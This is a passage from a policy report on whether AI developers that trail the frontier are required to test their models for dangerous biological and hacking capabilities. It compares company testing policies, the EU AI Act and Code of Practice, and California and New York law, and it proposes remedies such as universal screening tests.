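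xAI applied the argument examined in this report to hacking, reasoning that Grok 4.20 did not substantially increase the risk because it "does not exceed the current frontier of capabilities." The model solved 53% of the challenges in CyBench, up from 43% for Grok 4. That improvement amounts to about four of the benchmark's 40 challenges, which is too few to measure a model's capability precisely.

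A model could also be well behind the frontier that month and still be able to do serious damage. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that, in early April, Anthropic limited its new Mythos model to a handful of trusted organisations because of what it could do to computer systems. To show that Grok 4.20 was safe, xAI would have needed to compare it with a fixed threshold, or with a model that was both available to attackers and known to be harmless.

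### Tests as evidence about the company

In July 2025, soon after Grok 4 came out, Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes AI Lab Watch, wrote that xAI had run no dangerous-capability tests. He later added Hendrycks's reply. He noted that xAI had promised in February to publish a revised safety framework within three months and had not done so after five. He was less worried about Grok 4 than about how xAI would respond to warning signs in more dangerous models.

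Another commenter disagreed, arguing that people learn little that is new from safety frameworks and test reports, and that many companies use them to look responsible. None of the frameworks committed a company to stop if the risks became too high. The commenter thought that a company's public statements about the dangers, and the laws it supports, would be a better guide to its effect on the world. The commenter still thought that companies should keep their promises, and agreed that xAI had failed to do so.

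Stein-Perlman replied that even weak documents show how a company thinks. If a company calls a model safe because of badly designed tests, or misreads the results, it may make the same mistakes when the danger is greater. He also looks at what a company plans to do about a high score in biology. One company might add safeguards until the score falls to an acceptable level, while another might add safeguards and then have people attack them. The second approach shows a better understanding of misuse, because a low score on a fixed test is weak evidence that the safeguards will stop a determined attacker.

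The deeper disagreement was about which dangers matter. The commenter argued that misuse will not kill everyone and is therefore far less important than losing control of AI systems more capable than people. The commenter also thought that no AI company is likely to do anything that would make building such systems safe, so differences in how well companies test today's models hardly matter. Stein-Perlman also considers misuse less serious than some other risks, but he disagreed that these differences hardly matter, because he thinks a company's preparations could affect how things go when its models become dangerous.

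The commenter's argument is strongest as advice on priorities. If a company has only a few safety staff, the time they spend on biology questions leaves less for work on keeping control of future systems. But an engineered pandemic that killed millions of people would be a catastrophe even if humanity survived, and a test that helped prevent one would be worth running. The commenter also thought that models of equal capability from different companies are about equally dangerous, and that tests of capability are the ones that matter. Both claims are reasons to measure what a follower's model can do rather than rely on its developer's reputation.

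Stein-Perlman's argument has its own weakness, which is that a company judged by its tests can run a few easy ones for show. Running a public question set takes little effort and is weak evidence of a company's intentions. Better evidence would be giving outsiders access before release, publishing a result that makes the company look bad, or delaying a product because of one. By this standard, xAI's deletion of the UK AISI passage is stronger evidence about its openness than the scores it kept.

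AI Lab Watch was pessimistic about xAI's safety work in 2025, and independent reviewers were no more impressed the following year. That pessimism has been fairly accurate so far, but one company's record can't settle whether good testing now predicts good behaviour later.

### Which companies test

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine developers on evidence available up to 3 June 2026. A panel of seven researchers and governance experts gave each company a grade for risk assessment, which covers tests of dangerous capabilities, the quality of elicitation and human uplift trials, outside testing, independent review, and rewards for reporting security flaws. The panel assessed what companies had done with their current flagship models rather than what they had promised.

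| Company | Risk assessment | Overall grade | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| xAI | D− | F | No |
| Z.ai | F | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D− | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | No |

OpenAI came first in risk assessment because of its wider range of tests and its work with outside testers. xAI fell from fourth place overall to seventh. The Future of Life Institute said xAI's tests had "gaping holes", including a lack of data on whether its models could speed up AI research. It also said that crossing a threshold triggered no set procedure for deciding on a release.

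A year earlier, Ho and Berg had found no published information on biological testing from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. xAI has since published some and is the only one of the four that did not get an F for risk assessment.

All four companies with an F publish open-weight models, so they cannot withdraw a model if they have missed a danger. Mistral told AFP (via NDTV) that the index's framework does not suit its approach to developing models. This is a fair objection to some parts of the index, such as user monitoring, which is impossible once people run a model themselves, but a poor one to capability tests, which a developer can run on any model before publishing the weights.

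The grades depend largely on what companies disclose. An F could mean that a company ran no tests or that it ran them without telling anyone. The effect on outsiders is much the same, but a company that tests privately can at least change its own plans. Z.ai's grade may already be out of date, because its later decision to delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 depended on tests of the model's hacking ability.

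## Rules that tie testing duties to capability

Whether a law requires an AI developer to test its models depends mostly on how much computation the developer used for training and how much money it earns. What the models can do matters less, and publishing the weights rarely affects whether the duty applies.

### The European Union's moving definition

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" and to reduce that risk. A model falls into this category if it has "high impact capabilities", according to activeMind.legal's copy of *Article 51*. The European Commission can also add a model whose capabilities or impact it considers equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

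The European Commission's *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage of the Act, defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Read strictly, this rule is relative and has no margin, so it permanently exempts a developer that always stays five months behind the most advanced models.

The European Commission's *Article 51*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, still bases its classification of models on high-impact capabilities. Regulators presume that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can change that number as the technology develops.

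If Epoch AI's estimates are right, the presumption covers GPT-5 but narrowly misses DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is similarly capable. Followers often need less computation than the leader did, so they are the most likely to reach a dangerous level of capability without crossing a fixed compute threshold. If the computation needed to train a model of a given capability halved every nine months, as it did for labelling photographs, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two and a half years.

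A developer above the threshold can argue that its model should not be classed as posing systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the developer must show that the model poses no such risk, not just that safeguards have reduced it. The Commission also has wide discretion over which models count as matching the most advanced ones. A developer behind the leaders would therefore need good evidence about its model's capabilities to avoid the duty to test them.

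The experts who led the drafting of the systemic-risk chapter of the EU's Code of Practice want its duties to cover few companies. They assumed it would cover 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy. They warn that the compute threshold may soon cover hundreds of models. The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* also describes the chapter as relevant only to a "small number of providers".

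The experts suggest raising the threshold, using measures of capability, and giving developers a quick way to contest the presumption. They also want the Commission to announce that it will enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. This would help developers behind the frontier most, but it is the hardest suggestion to defend. If leading models gain a dangerous biological skill in spring and open-weight models have it by autumn, the skill is no longer specific to the frontier, even though more people can misuse it.

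### Models "similarly safe or safer" than another

The Code is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognised way to comply with the Act. A signatory must assess each systemic risk before putting a model on the market, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and add protections if it is not. Its testers must elicit at least as much capability from the model as the relevant attackers could. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. Qualified outsiders must also test the model.

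A signatory can skip the outside tests for a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on quick benchmarks of both general capability and capability in the field that poses the risk. The signatory must also foresee no new way for the model to cause that kind of harm, and know of no difference in safeguards or behaviour that would materially raise the risk.

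Unlike lighter testing duties for any developer behind the frontier, this relief requires a reference model whose risk is acceptable. A model past the danger level could not qualify just because a rival's model scores higher. If the rival model's risk is acceptable only because of its classifiers, a follower without equivalent classifiers would fail the comparison of safeguards.

The developer must also know the reference model well. The Code's safety chapter assumes this for a company's own models and for models whose parameters and other necessary details the company can examine. A large developer with many related models will easily find a reference. A newer company behind the leading developers may have only other companies' open-weight models to use, and it cannot learn from the weights alone how the original developer trained a model or what it found in its tests.

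One weakness is that a developer could base its exemption on a reference model that nobody tested thoroughly. A model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, as long as nobody has reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The Code applies the marginal-risk argument to security. A company need not follow the Code's rules for protecting a model against theft if the model is less capable than one that anyone can download. A thief would gain little from stealing such a model. The company still has to test the model, and it needs the results to show that the exemption applies in each dangerous field.

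Small and medium-sized companies can give less detail in their reports to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules, and can ask it for help with outside evaluations. Their size does not exempt them from testing.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI policy documents, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer that trains such a model is a "frontier developer", and it is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

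The two groups have very different duties. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework explaining how it sets thresholds, assesses catastrophic risk and uses outside testers. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its assessments and their results. The state does not specify any tests, so how demanding the duty is depends on what the developer promised in its framework.

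A frontier developer with less revenue must publish facts such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. These provisions do not require it to find out whether its model could help someone make a weapon.

California's legislators chose this limit deliberately. SB 53 includes the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". In another finding, the legislators acknowledged that such companies' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

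The law also rules out one version of the follower's argument. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can find in substantially the same form elsewhere, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model". A covered developer therefore can't dismiss dangerous output because a rival's model produces the same thing, though it could if the information were in a textbook.

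Earlier drafts would have required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law only requires developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Legislators also excluded models below the compute threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to change which developers the law covers, according to an Assembly analysis of later amendments.

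New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it uses the same thresholds as California, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Illinois' SB 315 also combines compute and revenue thresholds.

### When companies' own policies require tests

For large developers in California, a safety framework is now a legal document as well as a promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' frameworks, nine of which address when or how often the company will test. The table gives their wording as of December 2025. Anthropic has since replaced its policy.

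| Company | What leads to tests | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Every frontier model meant for outside release, and any other release with a "plausible chance" of crossing a threshold that existing safeguards do not address | Before release |
| Google DeepMind | A new frontier model, and later versions with important new abilities or a material rise in performance | Before and after release |
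| Amazon | New frontier models and major updates | During training and before release |
| Meta | Initial tests, then deeper ones if the model performs well enough | From the first test version |
| Microsoft | A quick assessment, then deeper tests if the model shows frontier capabilities | During and after initial training, before release, and at least every six months |
| Anthropic | Full tests after a fourfold rise in "effective compute", or six months of improvements in getting more out of models | Quick checks as needed |
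| Naver | A sixfold rise in performance, or three months since the last evaluation | Quarterly, for loss of control |
| G42 | Public and in-house benchmarks, then deeper tests if these can't rule out a danger | Throughout the model's life |
| Magic | A score above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test | At the end of a training run |

Amazon's policy comes closest to requiring a full set of tests for every major model. OpenAI's policy also covers some less prominent models, including smaller ones trained on a larger model's outputs if they prove unexpectedly capable. It treats releasing a model's weights as a change that can make earlier assessments out of date.

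Microsoft and Meta begin with a check that takes little work. Anthropic's old rule also saved work, because a model that was not "notably more capable" than the last fully tested one needed no further testing. "Effective compute" adjusts for better algorithms as well as longer training. The six-month limit kept the company from relying on an old result indefinitely.

Some testing triggers depend on how well rivals' models perform. Magic, a company that develops coding models, promised to test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it publicly if it exceeded "the current frontier of coding performance". A developer that always trails its rivals would never have to act on that promise. Magic also has a fixed trigger, a score on the LiveCodeBench benchmark, which a trailing developer would eventually reach. But the score measures programming ability, which provides little evidence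 about a model's abilities in biology, and reaching it only commits the company to adding a full testing plan to its policy.

G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, uses other developers' results more carefully. It presumes that its model is below a danger threshold if the model scores lower on benchmarks than an outside model that testers have found to be "definitively below" that threshold. This comparison works only if the benchmarks cover the dangerous skill.

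xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) names four public benchmarks for biology, chemistry and hacking but sets no score that would trigger deeper tests. It relies on basic refusals to prevent cyberattacks because outside testers found its models less capable than human professionals. That is a firmer reason than the one xAI gave for Grok 4.20, that the model did not exceed the current frontier, because human professionals don't improve every few months.

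These policies leave companies a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The study found that phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" make it hard to predict what a company will do or to establish whether it broke a promise. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but few actions would clearly violate a framework worded this vaguely.

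Many followers had no such document. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) listed frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai has since helped write the risk-management framework for open-weight models discussed earlier.

### One follower under all the rules

Suppose a company earns $40 million a year, publishes its models' weights and trails the frontier by five months. It trained its latest model with 9 × 10^24 operations, slightly fewer than Epoch's estimate for V4 Pro, and it offers the model in Europe and the United States. The model is close to a threshold for biological weapons, but the company doesn't know this because it has run no tests.

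| Rule | Does it require this company to test? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| EU compute presumption | No | A training run about 11% larger |
| EU designation by the Commission | Not unless the Commission acts | A decision that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models |
| EU Code of Practice | No | Signing the Code and having a model with systemic risk |
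| California's SB 53 | No | A training run about 11 times larger and revenue above $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | The same compute and revenue lines as in California |
| The company's own framework | Only if it has adopted one | A promise to test before every major release |

The Commission could still designate this model. The criteria for doing so, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. Officials can check these without a misuse test, but these criteria would not show whether the model is unusually capable in biology. Nobody has the misuse test result that would be the most convincing reason to designate it.

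The rules would apply to the company gradually as it grew. If it used 3 × 10^25 operations to train its next model, the EU would presume that the model posed systemic risk, but California would still require nothing. At 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the company would become a frontier developer in California and have to produce a transparency report, which would not need to include test results. It would have to publish risk assessments only once its revenue passed $500 million.

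A follower that adopted another company's policy might have to test much sooner. Under OpenAI's wording, it would have to test because there is a plausible chance that its model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in mid-2025, and a follower five months behind in late 2026 is well past ChatGPT Agent's general capability. Microsoft's policy would lead to a quick check, then to deeper tests if someone decided that the model had "frontier capabilities". Magic's promise to test before release would not apply, because the model does not exceed the coding frontier.

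G42's policy would start with benchmarks in biology and hacking. The company would then look for an outside model that scored higher than its own and was definitely below the threshold. It would probably have to use an older model, because several leading developers now say their newest ones may be dangerous in biology. G42's model would need in-depth tests if it scored higher than the older one.

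### Screening every model

The most direct remedy is to require every developer of general-purpose models to run an inexpensive screening test, and to run full tests on any model that scores above a fixed level in a dangerous field. The Code's safety chapter already includes a version of this for the models it covers. Signatories run quick automated evaluations at chosen points in a model's life and assess the model more thoroughly if the results warrant it. Microsoft, Meta and G42 use similar steps, and the Frontier Model Forum describes quick comparisons as common practice among its members.

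A small developer could afford the screen more easily than the full tests. At the hypothetical price of $50,000 used earlier, a screen would cost the company with $40 million in yearly revenue about 0.1% of that revenue. A $2 million laboratory trial would cost it 5%, compared with 0.4% for a company with $500 million in revenue. The first model would cost more to test than later ones, because someone has to learn how to run the tests and prepare a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests.

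Testing also takes time. If the company allowed the Code's 20 business days and did nothing else in the meantime, it would release its model about a month later, and a five-month lag would become six. It could avoid much of the delay by testing an earlier version while it finished the product, as Microsoft and Amazon plan to do, but it would have to check that the final training had not added anything important.

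The main gap is that a model could score too low because of poor elicitation or a benchmark that misses the skill in question. A rule could require developers to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, give it a minimum set of tools, and let regulators repeat a sample of the screens. The rule would also have to define who counts as a developer, or thousands of firms that make trivial changes to existing models would have to repeat the original developer's work.

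A rule for every developer would also be harder to enforce than one for 15 companies. A government may not know that a small team has trained a model until the team publishes the weights online. Even so, the team would know what others expected of it, and hosting companies could ask for its test results before offering the model to their customers.

### Testing before weights become public

A government could instead require stronger tests whenever a developer plans to publish a model's weights. Tse and colleagues favour such tests, and OpenAI's framework mentions fine-tuning the model during tests if the company plans to release the weights. The Code's safety chapter requires safeguards that suit the form of release. One example it gives is withholding the weights at first.

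This trigger would apply to our follower no matter how little computation it used. The company could run the cheaper steps of OpenAI's gpt-oss test itself and bring in a better-equipped tester only if the results were close to the threshold.

A test tied to publication would miss a hosted model with few filters, such as the distilled model in the earlier hard cases, and a model whose weights someone steals. It also shouldn't put the same burden on every set of weights. A small model that can barely hold a conversation would pass a simple screen, and requiring weeks of adversarial training would mostly stop students and universities from sharing their work.

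Some of the companies that signed the July letter against a ban on open weights might also oppose a costly test that developers of hosted models could avoid. A rule could require screening for all models and add fine-tuning tests only before a developer publishes its weights. This would answer part of the objection, because the extra tests would address a risk that only publication creates.

### Public and shared testing

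Small developers would not have to build every test themselves if a public institute or an industry group did some of the work. The Code encourages companies to share evaluation methods and equipment. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a template that any company can copy for free, so a small developer wouldn't need a large legal team to write its first policy. Running a detailed laboratory trial twice a year, as METR suggests, would also spread the cost of the most expensive evidence.

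At the prices above, screening the 165 public models that Kumar and Manning forecast for the end of 2028 would cost the public about $8 million, while running a laboratory trial on each would cost $330 million in total. An institute could therefore offer the screen to everyone and reserve trials for a few models close to a threshold.

Skilled staff may be harder to find than money. The experts who led the work on the Code want the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, with higher pay and faster hiring. They point to the UK's AISI, which recruited researchers from leading laboratories though it had no rules to enforce. If the institute had a long queue for testing, a follower would have to delay its release or release without a result.

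The present relief for small companies is uncertain. The AI Office "may provide" them with support, but this does not entitle them to a free test. The Code also lets a developer proceed without outside evaluators if it has searched properly and found none who are qualified, although it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Small companies are the most likely to need this exception, because good evaluators have better-paying clients.

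Public testing also requires trust between a developer and a government. A Chinese company may not want to give an unreleased model to an American institute, and the institute may not want to share sensitive biological questions with the company. Testing through the developer's own government would be easier to arrange, but outsiders would need a reason to believe the result.

### Borrowing another developer's results

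The Code and G42's policy both let a developer save work by comparing its model with one that others have already assessed. The comparison takes little more work than a screening test, and it may be the only capability check worth running for a small firm that fine-tunes a customer-service model.

A follower that trained its own model gets the saving only if it can find a suitable reference model. A leader's detailed report on a safe model would help most, and the leader could make it more useful by publishing the model's scores, measured without safeguards, on tests that others can run. Leaders have little commercial reason to help competitors this way. A regulator that received the reports could keep a list of acceptable reference models and their scores, which would also stop developers from choosing whichever model made theirs look safest.

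If testers missed a danger in a popular open-weight model, every developer that cited it as a safe reference would repeat the mistake. When a model loses its status as a safe reference, the Code gives companies that relied on it six months to find another or complete the work they had skipped. In the meantime, a company could keep a hosted model running under extra restrictions, but it could not recall weights it had already published.

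Small differences can also add up. Suppose a rule ignores increases of up to 2 points, and a reference model scores 90 on the scale where 100 is dangerous. If each new model could serve as the reference for the next, five releases could take the score from 90 to 100 without any of them exceeding the limit. The Code calls for a wide safety margin, which should prevent this if companies apply it well. Comparing every new model with the original reference would be a simpler protection, because the second release would be 4 points above it, which is over the limit.

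### Duties on the company as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal sets its threshold at $1 billion of yearly research spending, which would exclude our follower. California's revenue threshold has a similar effect, although it works together with a compute threshold. These rules cost small developers nothing and are cheap to administer, since a regulator can identify the covered companies before they train anything.

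Company-wide duties suit problems that arise before any release. In California, for example, large frontier developers must regularly send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Testing the finished product would not reveal how many people could copy the weights, or whether managers acted on earlier warnings. The largest developers can also afford open-ended searches that might reveal dangers nobody yet has a test for.

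But Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their proposal does not address dangerous models from small companies that follow the leading developers. A legislature could apply their proposed duties to large companies and add the screen for everyone else. The most expensive obligations would still depend on a company's size.

California's review is unlikely to add such a screen by itself. By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes needed to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". It must also consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify this. This process could raise the compute threshold as leading developers advance, making the law less likely to cover a trailing developer whose model had just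 become dangerous.
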